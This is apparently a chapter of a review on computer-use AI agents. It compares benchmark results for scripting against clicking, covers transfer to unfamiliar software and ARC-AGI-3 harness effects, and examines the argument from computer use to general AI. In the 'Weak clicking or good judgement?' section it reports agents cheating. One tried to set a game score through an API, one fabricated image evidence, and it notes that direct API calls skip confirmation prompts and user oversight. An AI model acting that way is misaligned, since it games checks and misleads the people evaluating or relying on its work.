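Epoch AI used the blank-cell task as an example in its 2025 review of OSWorld. One reviewer classified all 361 tasks, and a second gave an opinion on a random sample. The reviewers adjusted the percentages for how often they agreed.

About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, a window for typing commands. In one, the agent must force-quit a frozen word processor from the command line. In about 30% more, commands and Python scripts can replace much of the intended clicking. An agent could therefore complete almost half the benchmark's tasks with little or no use of the interface. Some agents chose code even when their harness had no tool for running it. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, installed openpyxl to collect contact details in a spreadsheet.

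Epoch AI also found that the hardest part of many tasks was working out what a vague instruction meant. One task is to align the first textbox on each of three slides. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two slides the box belongs to a group. The reviewers disagreed about whether the task was too ambiguous to be fair.

They gave no exact share for such tasks, but reasoned that ambiguity affects at most 28%, because people completed 72% of the original benchmark. That limit covers only ambiguity that made people fail. People may have completed other ambiguous tasks by guessing correctly, so the share of tasks that depend on interpretation could be higher.

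The official results now separate the two routes more clearly. Yutori's copy of the table marks which entries used coding actions or the accessibility tree, and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% with neither. Even if it had scripted every task that Epoch AI considered scriptable, about 45% of the total, it would still have completed about three-quarters of the tasks that need the interface (41 of the remaining 55 percentage points). The best current models can evidently operate ordinary software by looking and clicking, at least on short tasks.

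### Coding agents on the same tasks

*OSWorld* is also more open to code than the 2025 review suggested. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (May 2026) reported a test of Codex and Claude Code, two command-line products normally used to write software. The researchers installed each one inside the OSWorld-Verified environments and gave it each task's wording, with no added system for controlling the interface.

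| Model | Vision and clicking | Coding agent | Coding agent after an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 54.0% (Codex) | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 49.9% (Claude Code) | 68.5% |

The coding agents were 25 to 28 points behind on the benchmark's own checks, and the audit removed about two-thirds of that gap. But the audit covered only the coding agents, so the last column isn't strictly comparable with the scores for clicking.

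Li and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running GPT-5.5 through the interface and through the command line, then scoring both with the same judge. The command-line agent received no screenshots and controlled the browser through code. The judge, also GPT-5.5, could inspect the computer and had the official criteria, but it accepted any route that did what the user wanted. People then reviewed its reasoning.

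| Program | Success, command line | Success, vision | Steps, command line | Steps, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Calc | 91.5% | 89.4% | 9.8 | 30.3 |
| LibreOffice Writer | 78.3% | 87.0% | 11.3 | 27.6 |
| GIMP | 57.7% | 42.3% | 17.9 | 24.7 |
| Several programs | 79.2% | 83.7% | 16.4 | 42.3 |
| All tasks | 79.1% | 77.3% | 14.3 | 29.0 |

The overall difference of 1.8 points is too small to favour either route, but the command line took half as many steps. An agent that never looks at the screen can thus score almost the same as one that only looks and clicks. An OSWorld score doesn't show how well an agent operates an interface unless the reader knows which route it took.

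The command-line agent did well partly because it was free to edit files. *GUI vs. CLI* compared the two approaches on 440 tasks, but let command-line agents change a document only through a prepared set of commands for each program. GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% of the tasks by clicking and 24.3% with the commands. On spreadsheets, it scored 61.1% by clicking and zero with the commands.

The prepared commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the benchmark's checks. When the researchers supplied the missing commands, the score of the best command-line agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. They used the checks to decide which commands to supply, so 69.3% is an upper estimate. Still, most of the original deficit came from missing commands rather than the model.

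Real software also varies in how much of it code can control. *GUIOpsBench* (2026) examined two months of cloud-computing work at one company and found that staff completed 89% of requests entirely through the interface. Some settings had no equivalent command, but an agent might have scripted some of the work that staff did through the interface.

Code is most useful when a task involves many items. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compared operating the interface with running commands on 45 phone tasks selected to favour commands. Commands had the largest advantage in tasks that total or rank many records (about 52 percentage points) and tasks that filter records by several conditions (about 41 points).

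### Adding tools to an agent that can click

Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWorld-MCP*, gave agents 158 ready-made tools alongside the mouse and keyboard. The tools used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to other software. One tool could copy a spreadsheet column in a single call. Each model attempted the 361 OSWorld tasks three times with the tools and three times without, in the same harness. These are the average scores with a limit of 50 steps.

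| Model | Clicking only | Clicking and tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 43.3% | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 13.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | 0.9 |

Tools most helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, two strong general models that were bad at clicking. They did little for Claude Sonnet 4, which could already click fairly well. They also did little for Qwen2.5-VL, even though it was bad at clicking, so an agent also has to use the tools well to benefit.

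The tools may have suited the test unusually well, since the researchers had o3 write code for the OSWorld tasks and turned 72 successful solutions into candidate tools. Reviewers did later remove the tools that fitted only one task.

Jia and colleagues conclude that models use tools too rarely, because the highest "tool invocation rate" was only 36.3%, but this low rate mostly reflects failed tasks. The rate counts a task only if the agent both made the choice about tools that reviewers preferred and completed the task, so it can't exceed the success rate. Claude Sonnet 4, which had the highest rate, completed 43.3% of tasks, so it made the preferred choice in about 84% of its successes.

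Choosing a tool became harder when the list was longer. The harness normally showed the model only the tools for the program in use. When it showed all 158 tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score with a 15-step limit fell from 20.5% to 15.5%.

### Four interfaces in one program

OSWorld-MCP still treats a tool call and a click as separate actions. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), an open project from Alibaba, lets the model write programs that combine the two. It distinguishes four interfaces, each of which lets an agent observe and act.

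| Interface | What the agent observes | How it acts | Use in a spreadsheet task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI | A screenshot | Clicks, drags and types at a position | Check that Calc shows the filled cells |
| Accessibility tree | Names, types and values of elements | Operates an element directly | Press a button without moving the user's pointer |
| Command line | The output of commands | Runs commands and scripts | Fill the blanks in the file |
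| API | Replies from a service | Sends requests to the service | Look up a missing exchange rate |

Zhou and colleagues call an agent a generalist if the model itself decides what to observe, how to act and how to organise its work. They write one step as

(qₜ, pₜ, mₜ₊₁) ∼ π(· | mₜ, oₜ)

Here oₜ is the latest observation and mₜ is the agent's working state, including the task and its plan. The model uses these to choose the views to request next (qₜ), the program to run (pₜ) and the updated working state (mₜ₊₁). An agent limited to the GUI is a special case in which qₜ is always a screenshot, pₜ is a single mouse or keyboard action, and a fixed rule in the harness determines what stays in the working state.

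Because pₜ is a program, it can contain loops and conditions that check each result before continuing, whereas a batch of clicks is fixed in advance. In one recorded attempt, GPT-6 Astra's program clicked a spreadsheet button that generated contracts, then read the completion status and inspected the new files before clicking a second button to create email drafts. In another, the program compared an email draft with a saved version and clicked Send only if they matched.

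In both examples the code operated the interface instead of avoiding it, so counting "code actions" can be misleading. Li and colleagues found that 33.9% of GPT-5.5's tool calls on their benchmark used the dedicated GUI tools. When they also counted commands that took screenshots or controlled the mouse and keyboard, the share rose to 62.9%.

Zhou and colleagues tested their design on the 82 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 that work without internet access. They measured how each main part affected three models' partial scores.

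| Model | GUI with batched actions | GUI and command line | Programs combining both | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.9% | 57.2% | 62.4% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.0% | 50.9% | 56.7% | 57.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.6% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.9% |

Taking away the command line lowered these models' scores by 10 to 26 points, the difference between the first two score columns. Programs added another 5 to 7 points with the same access to the computer, so how an agent combines interfaces matters, as well as which ones it has. The full system also lets the model decide when to take a screenshot and keep its own list of unfinished work, which changed scores by less than 2 points.

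Across all eight models, the full system raised the average partial score from 45.3% to 64.9% and reduced steps by 53%. The share of tasks completed in full also rose, from 36.6% to 46.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

These runs used only the GUI and the command line, so they don't measure the value of the accessibility tree or APIs, and none of them removed the GUI. Li and colleagues tested each interface alone on their own 114 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 35.1% with both interfaces, 3.5% with only the command line and 1.8% with only the GUI. They had accepted only tasks that needed both, so low scores with one interface were almost guaranteed. In the GUI-only runs, screenshots also overflowed the model's context before the task ended. The result confirms that some work needs both interfaces, but it doesn't show how common such work is.

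### Weak clicking or good judgement?

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that agents turn to code because they can't use interfaces as people do. The company is building a separate model for controlling the mouse and keyboard, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. In one of its main examples, from OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 had to book a hotel suite. It read the website's source code, found an internal API and sent the reservation there directly. Steelman Labs points out that this is more complicated than clicking through the booking page, and concludes that a model does it only because clicking is unreliable.

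The company also cites WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that need quick reactions and precise movements. People complete over 95% of them, while models complete far fewer. This result is the most convincing part of the company's case, and it is consistent with the missed clicks on moving pop-ups described in the previous section.

The broader claim, that agents bypassed the interface in most OSWorld 2.0 tasks, fits GPT-5.5 better than Claude Opus 4.7, which divided its work about evenly between code and the interface. Something that is complicated for a person may also be easy for a model. When GPT-5.5 attempted the original OSWorld tasks both ways, clicking worked about as often as code but took twice as many steps, so even an agent that was good at both would have a reason to write a script.

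Zhou and colleagues take the opposite view. They judge a system by how well it completes work by any means that works, and they see the skill as choosing the right interface at each step. People already judge each other this way. When an accountant fills 30,000 cells with a formula, nobody suspects them of doing it to hide poor mouse skills.

Good judgement also means rejecting shortcuts that defeat the purpose of the task. In an OSWorld 2.0 task that involved playing a game, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to set its score to 150 through an API. Li and colleagues describe an agent that had to capture eight views of a diagram in an editor. It captured the first in the editor, then made two of the others in Python by pasting together pieces of that image. Fabricated evidence and similar cheating accounted for 35.2% of the failures they analysed in three leading models, while errors in visual grounding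 accounted for less than 4%.

Using code instead of the interface can remove safeguards even when it isn't cheating. *GUIOpsBench* notes that cloud consoles show previews and ask for confirmation before a change takes effect, and a direct API call skips these steps. *ClawGUI* (2026) adds that users can't easily watch or interrupt work done through commands.

The OpenGCUA results give some support to both views. GLM-5.3-Flash scored only 29.6% by clicking and gained 35 points from the full system, while GPT-6 Astra started at 67.1% and gained 9. This fits the view that code makes up for weak clicking, although a model with a higher score also has less room to improve. But weak clicking can't be the only reason to use code, because Astra found small targets better than any other model in the earlier grounding comparison, yet it still gained from code and needed 67% fewer steps.

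### A test that would separate the two explanations

Researchers could run one model on the same tasks under three conditions: interface only, code only, and a free choice. Each task would need several runs. Let gᵢ, cᵢ and fᵢ be the success rates on task i in those three conditions. The cost of bad choices is then roughly

shortfall = (1/N) Σᵢ [max(gᵢ, cᵢ) − fᵢ]

An agent that always picks the better route has a shortfall of about zero, and one that combines the routes well can have a negative shortfall. Three imaginary agents show how the results would differ, assuming each agent's success rates stay the same from task to task.

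| Agent | Interface only | Code only | Free choice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 80% | 80% | Chooses well, but code makes up for weak clicking |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | Can use either route and may choose the faster one |
| C | 80% | 50% | 55% | Writes scripts when clicking would work better |

Both sides can be right about the same agent. Agent A, for example, is good at choosing despite being bad at clicking. The interface-only score tests Steelman Labs' claim, and the shortfall tests the agent's judgement.

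Li and colleagues' OSWorld comparison has no free-choice condition, and Zhou and colleagues' study has no code-only condition. Computer Agent Arena provides some evidence of agents like C, because agents with extra tools there often chose the wrong tool when handling users' own requests.

A second experiment could train a model to click better without changing its programming ability. If the model then writes fewer scripts on the same tasks, it was writing some of them because it clicked poorly. If it writes just as many, speed or habit is the more likely reason. The tasks should include some where clicking is quicker than writing a script, such as changing one setting, and some in programs that can't be controlled through code.

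## Transfer to unfamiliar software and unfamiliar environments

A high benchmark score may come from practice with the programs in the benchmark. OSWorld's tasks use a small set of programs on one version of Linux, and developers have been able to prepare for them since 2024. Transfer is how much of its success an agent keeps when the software or environment differs from what it trained on. Transfer is better evidence of general ability than a slightly higher score on familiar tasks.

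### Four degrees of unfamiliarity

The budget task could become unfamiliar in several ways.

| What changes | Example | What the agent can no longer rely on |
|---|---|---|
| The layout | Calc with a dark theme, larger text and the toolbar moved to the side | Remembered positions and colours |
| The program | A spreadsheet program the agent has never used | Remembered menus and shortcuts |
| The operating system | The same work on a Mac instead of Linux | Habits such as pressing Ctrl+S to save |
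| The rules | A program with unlabelled controls, no instructions and no stated goal | Knowing what the controls do or what counts as success |

Each change to the software or environment removes a way of succeeding without general skill. If an agent's score on familiar tasks rises from 80% to 85%, its developers may just have given it more practice with Calc. An agent that keeps its score after the toolbar moves must be finding buttons by their labels and icons. To succeed in a new spreadsheet program, it needs general knowledge of spreadsheets, such as that a total usually sits below the figures it adds up. On a new operating system, it also has to notice when its habits stop working. If nobody has told it the rules or the goal, it has to learn them during the task, because earlier practice can only help it make a good guess.

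An unfamiliar environment isn't always harder than unfamiliar software. A version of Linux with a slightly different desktop may be easier to handle than an engineering program with hundreds of strange icons. It is also hard to be sure that software is new to a model, because developers seldom publish a full account of the model's training data.

### Breadth and depth

*OS-MAP*, the 2025 benchmark with a different bottleneck at each level, measures breadth and depth separately. Depth is how much of the work the agent does without help. At the first level, the user dictates each step. At the second, the user gives only a goal. At the third, the agent must also handle surprises, and at the fourth, it must coordinate several programs. The fifth level, for agents that offer help without being asked, has no tasks yet.

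Breadth is the range of work an agent can do at a given depth. A narrow agent might only manage calendars. A broader one handles documents, email and scheduling, and the broadest works across most of six areas, which include study, entertainment and system management. A single average could hide the difference between a deep but narrow agent that runs a calendar unaided and a broad but shallow one that carries out dictated clicks in any program.

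*OS-MAP* breaks down its main results by depth. UI-TARS-72B completed 48.0% of tasks at the lowest level, 14.0% at the next, 1.0% at the third and none at the fourth. People's completion rate fell from 96.0% to 59.5% over the same four levels. Current agents would do far better, but a low score on unfamiliar software in newer benchmarks may still reflect longer tasks rather than the unfamiliarity.

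### Changing the screen but not the task

The cleanest test of transfer to a new layout keeps the task fixed and changes only the screen. *OpenApps* (2025) does this with six small apps, including a messenger, a calendar and maps. Researchers can vary each app's appearance and content independently, for example by switching to a dark theme or a larger font. Agents were fairly consistent when they repeated a task in one version of an app, but many agents' success rates on the same tasks fluctuated by more than 50% across versions. A test with only one version of each app could therefore make an agent look much better or worse than it is.

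*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which reviews many such benchmarks, notes that the OpenApps programs are purpose-built and lack the full depth of commercial software. The size of the effect may therefore differ in real products. But agents are unlikely to be more reliable in a crowded commercial program if a new theme can make them fail in a simple calendar.

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on clean and disturbed versions of 207 tasks on websites and phones. The 42 kinds of disturbance include larger text, a rotated screen, pop-ups, delayed loading and misleading labels, but the goal and the criteria for success stay the same. Each agent attempted each task three times in each condition, and a task counted as completed if at least one attempt succeeded.

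Every agent did worse on the disturbed versions, with relative drops of 13.8% to 78.6%. An agent that completed half the clean tasks would complete about 43% of the disturbed ones after the smallest drop and 11% after the largest. Six of the seven agents used GPT-5.5, so a strong model doesn't guarantee robustness. The limit of ten steps per run probably made the drops larger, since closing a pop-up uses a step.

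Even when an agent succeeded in both conditions, it usually took a different route. Wu and colleagues counted the steps that would have to be added, removed or replaced to turn one route into the other, and found about eight such changes for every ten steps. Agents also vary between runs on an unchanged screen, so the disturbances may not explain all of the difference.

### OSWorld-Pro: rare programs and unusual desktops

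OSWorld-Pro, which Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA released in September 2026, tests unfamiliar programs and operating systems with 305 tasks. It divides them into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, and an agent generally has to complete one before it can start the next. The tasks fall into three sets:

- Diversity (117 tasks) uses programs that are rare in other benchmarks, such as Archive Manager and LibreOffice Draw.
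- Coordination (109 tasks) requires at least four programs in each task.
- Robustness (79 tasks) uses unusual versions of Linux and unusual desktops.

The benchmark covers 13 graphical interfaces and 19 Linux distributions, which are versions of Linux packaged by different groups. OSWorld has one of each. A different interface may move the menus, change how windows open and close, or leave out the familiar row of program icons.

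People labelled each step of recorded attempts, producing 67,264 labels in more than 5,000 hours of work. Dong and colleagues used these labels to choose an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which then scored the models. The table gives the share of tasks in which each model completed every feasible subgoal.

| Model | Overall | Diversity | Coordination | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 78.6% | 83.5% | 68.4% |
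| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 82.1% | 81.7% | 60.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 81.2% | 70.6% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 76.1% | 70.6% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 55.1% | 66.7% | 58.7% | 32.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 46.2% | 43.1% | 24.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 40.2% | 30.3% | 10.1% |

Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% on the original OSWorld and MiniMax M3 scored 75.2%, a gap of 8 points. On OSWorld-Pro the gap is 47 points. Some of MiniMax M3's drop must come from the longer tasks, because it completed only 40.2% of the Diversity set. But it did much worse on the Robustness set, where it completed 8 of 79 tasks (10%).

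The Robustness tasks differ from the other tasks in more than the desktop, so they could simply be harder. But GPT-5.6 Sol did better on Robustness than on any other set, which counts against this explanation. Unfamiliar desktops evidently caused much more trouble for some models than for others. Dong and colleagues suggest that the open models had trained mostly on Ubuntu, the version of Linux in OSWorld, because developers have little commercial reason to collect data on rare desktops.

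Claude Opus 5 may score well because it learned general principles that apply to any desktop, or because it trained on a wider range of desktops. We can't tell which from the scores alone. Small differences between the top scores also mean little, because with 79 tasks the uncertainty on a score near 75% is about 10 points in either direction.

### Clicks, drags and the limits of the judge

OSWorld-Pro also records how often each type of action moved a feasible subgoal forward.

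| Model | Click | Drag or move | Keyboard | Scroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 74.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% |

Dragging was less reliable than clicking for all five models. It requires the agent to get two positions right instead of one, and to know what the program will do when the button is released. Claude Opus 4.8 was much better at dragging than its predecessor, which Dong and colleagues take as a sign of deliberate training.

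MiniMax M3 often missed simple targets, such as the button that closes a window. It completed three-quarters of OSWorld's tasks, which it could hardly have done if it had clicked that badly there. Perhaps it clicks less accurately on unfamiliar screens, but a difference in the setup, such as a wrongly scaled screenshot, could also cause the misses. The figures combine all three sets of tasks, so they don't show how its clicking changed on the unusual desktops.

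Unfamiliar software may also lack a feature the agent expects, which can make a subgoal impossible. Claude Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on impossible subgoals, compared with 39.8 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 80.7 for MiniMax M3. Opus 5 still wasted 59 steps in one attempt on actions unrelated to the goal, although it completed every subgoal.

The AI judge agreed with the human labels on whether a subgoal was complete 94.1% of the time, close to the 95.6% for an independent human reviewer. It did worse at judging whether a step made progress, scoring 74.7 out of 100 against the reviewer's 94.1. The figures for clicks and drags depend on these judgements of progress, so they are less reliable than the completion scores.

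Completion scores can also be wrong, because one mistaken judgement about a subgoal can change the result for a whole task. If the judge's errors were independent, it would get all nine subgoals right in only about 58% of tasks (0.941⁹ ≈ 0.58). Errors probably cluster in difficult tasks, which would raise that figure. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, also scored its own attempts. It gave four Claude models higher overall scores than itself, which makes strong favouritism unlikely, but it gave itself the highest score on the Robustness set.

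### From phones to desktops, and from Linux to Windows

In 2025, Agent S2 did about as well on Windows tasks as on OSWorld's Linux tasks, so it wasn't limited to Linux. But the two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the similar scores don't show that it works equally well on both operating systems. Testing that would require giving the agent the same files, programs and requests on each.

*GUI-AC* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer in GUI grounding more directly. It trained a model first on phone screens, then on desktop screens, then on websites, and tested it on all three after each stage. The table gives the results on ScreenSpot-v2. The top row is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general model of the kind usually used as a starting point for such training.

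| Model | Phone icons | Desktop text | Desktop icons | Web text | Web icons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 74.4% | 78.9% | 58.6% | 76.9% | 64.5% |
| After phone training only | 82.1% | 89.2% | 75.0% | 82.5% | 68.5% |
| After phone, desktop and web training | 82.5% | 95.4% | 77.4% | 86.3% | 71.4% |

The model trained only on phones found 75.0% of desktop icons, 16 points more than the general model, and further training on desktops and websites added just 2 points. Much of the skill of matching a phrase to an icon evidently carries over between platforms. The starting model also matters. When Lin and colleagues trained the older SeeClick on phones alone, it found only 15.4% of text targets on websites. Newer general models have already seen many kinds of screen, so desktops are more familiar to them than phone-only training would suggest.

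### ARC-AGI-3: working out the rules

In the tests above, the agent knows its goal and can usually rely on some knowledge of how software works. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of small puzzle games that removes both advantages by giving the player no instructions and no objective. The foundation is a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet.

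Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Suppose that one key moves a blue square, that touching a yellow cell removes a wall, and that the level ends when the square enters a ring. The player has to discover these rules by acting. It must try the keys (exploration), infer what they do (modelling), guess that the ring is the target (goal-setting) and find a route that touches the yellow cell (planning). Later levels combine these rules with new ones.

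The ARC-AGI-3 games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to avoid resemblance to existing games. The screen changes only when the player acts. Models receive each frame as text, so the benchmark doesn't require reading screenshots or clicking precisely. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as isolating abstract reasoning, and argues that real tasks require the same planning and adaptation. Real tasks also require many other abilities, so success on these games can't replace a test on real software.

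Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it on their first attempt. It then compares the number of actions a model takes on a level, a, with the number taken by a typical person who completed that level, h. The score for the level is

S = (h/a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. The test stops a model that takes five times as many, so the lowest score for completing a level is 4%. Squaring the ratio of the person's actions to the model's penalises agents that find the answer by trying everything. An agent that used this kind of search won a preview contest in 2025 with 12.58% on three hidden games.

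Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, the score is

E = Σ l·Sₗ / Σ l

where l is the number of the level. In a five-level game, a model that matches the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions on those levels, it scores 10%. A model can earn a small bonus for beating the human on a level, but the total can't exceed 100%.

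The foundation says that people can solve every game, but an ordinary person would not necessarily score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From 7.8% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best general model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The table shows later scores on the semi-private set, 55 games that the foundation keeps hidden from developers as far as possible.

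| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% |

OpenAI's announcement listed a score of 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those scores come from different harnesses. With the standard harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain for two months.

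The two harnesses differ mainly in what information they keep for the model. OpenAI found that the official harness kept Sol's past moves and brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every action. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI's version keeps the reasoning and replaces a long history with a summary, a method called compaction. On the public games, these two changes raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to a sixth.

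Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 98.0% at low reasoning effort with the provider adapter, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort with the standard harness. Astra's best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000, than its best run without it, at $26,000.

ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because the foundation thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games with it. It also keeps the adapter, which shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but accepted this if they state the settings and cost clearly. The adapter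 doesn't contain strategies for the games, so 99.9% is a fair measure of Astra as people use it.

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra also took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It tracked each game in its own compact notation, recording the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the moves it planned. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, then extended it to handle combat and moving patrols as it encountered them. The foundation's staff had expected even successful models to need far more exploration than people. They now think that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

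The foundation nevertheless wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules, definite endings and a narrow format. ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't state the harness for each score, shows that other companies soon caught up. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 97.7%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and GPT-6.2 100%. Smaller models were still far behind, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%.

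### Playing commercial video games

Commercial games include some of what ARC-AGI-3 leaves out, such as detailed pictures, menus and sometimes a world that moves while the player thinks. Cradle, a 2024 research system built on GPT-4o, used screenshots, a keyboard and a mouse to play games as different as Red Dead Redemption 2, Stardew Valley and Cities: Skylines. It used the same general design for ordinary office software. But its designers adapted parts of it to each game, so its range depended on their work as well as on the model.

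SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, focused more on transfer. It combines the Gemini model with training on many 3D games, and follows instructions by using a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind tested it in games excluded from its training, including the Viking survival game ASKA, and in worlds generated by another AI model. SIMA 2 did better in the new games than the original SIMA. The new games still involved activities it already knew from training, including walking, collecting materials and opening menus.

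General models now play some games without game-specific training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed using only what was on the screen, and beat Slay the Spire through the computer-use tool in Codex. It also beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended.

The sequel is the best of these examples, because Sol couldn't have read a guide to it during training. But it shares many rules with the original, which players had discussed for years. FireRed dates from 2004, and many guides to it are online. These are also individual successes, reported without a failure rate. They show that a general model can keep playing a long game through an ordinary interface, but they are weaker evidence about learning new rules than results on a hidden ARC-AGI-3 game.

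### Learning something new or having practised something similar

Developers already know the format of the hidden games, though not their details. They have been able to study the public games since the 2025 preview, and could generate thousands of imitations, have a model solve them and train on the successful attempts. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this domain-specific overfitting, as distinct from training on the test games themselves. Its designers believe something similar happened with their earlier puzzles. For example, Gemini 3's reasoning used the correct numbers for the puzzles' colours, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour.

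Claude Opus 5's result on ARC-AGI-3 raised the same suspicion. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares it with the model's performance on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 in Witness, but by much less than in ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games.

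Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation replied that one bad game could be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games but lost by a wide margin overall. Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement, and results from two Witness games can't settle the question. OpenAI says its two harness settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement doesn't cover Astra's training data.

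Astra's results count against simple memorisation. The standard harness, which discards the model's earlier reasoning, lowered its score by 37 points. The drop should have been small if Astra had been recalling solutions, so it must have been working things out during each game and building on what it found. It may still have learned how to investigate such games from thousands of similar ones. People also learn new games faster after playing many others, so such practice doesn't mean that Astra wasn't really learning. But it does limit how far the result extends, because the same habits might help less outside turn-based grid puzzles.

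Results on real software confirm that skill with familiar software and the ability to learn new rules quickly don't always go together. GPT-5.5 completed more than three-quarters of OSWorld-Verified by looking at the screen and clicking, but scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness explains some of that failure, but probably not all of it, since Sol still scored well below Astra after OpenAI fixed the same problem. Astra scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 but completed fewer than half of the long OSWorld 2.0 tasks in the OpenGCUA study.

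A direct test could combine the two by changing the rules of a working program. Researchers might build a spreadsheet in which Enter moves the selection up instead of down, and saving requires two commands in an unusual order. They would give the agent ten similar tasks without telling it about the changes, and let it keep its memory from one task to the next. An agent that relies on old habits would make the same mistakes on the tenth task as on the first, while one that learns would need fewer corrections each time. If researchers ran the test before developers could train on copies of the program, practice would be a much less likely explanation for any success.

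## The argument from computer use to general AI, premise by premise

An agent that learned the altered spreadsheet's rules would show that it can adapt to unfamiliar software. Many researchers and companies hope that computer use will lead much further, to general AI. Their argument has four premises:

1. People do much of their intellectual work on computers.
2. A screen, mouse and keyboard give access to nearly all of that work.
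3. An agent that was competent across that whole range would have general capability.
4. Present progress in computer use is progress towards that competence.

If all four premises are true, better computer-use agents bring general AI closer. But "competent" can have a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, a competent agent can operate any program. It can open the tax software, fill in the boxes and submit the form. In the strong sense, it can also do the work people use the program for, such as knowing which expenses the user may deduct.

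The argument works only if "competent" has the same meaning in premises 3 and 4. In the weak sense of the word, premise 4 is easy to defend, because agents now operate ordinary software well. But premise 3 is then false, since someone can learn every menu in a tax program without learning any tax law. In the strong sense, premise 3 is close to true by definition, but premise 4 needs much more evidence.

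### Universe, World of Bits and ACT-1

Most of the argument appears in OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), the announcement of a platform for "measuring and training an AI's general intelligence". An agent in Universe saw a screen's pixels and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI pointed out that the same interface could in principle let an agent edit a spreadsheet, retouch a photo or design a building, which is premise 2. The first release had about a thousand environments, most of them simple browser games.

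OpenAI wanted to build something more general than systems like AlphaGo, which had beaten the world champion at Go but couldn't learn a different board game from an explanation. It hoped for a single agent that could use its experience in some environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly, which it said would be "a major step towards general intelligence".

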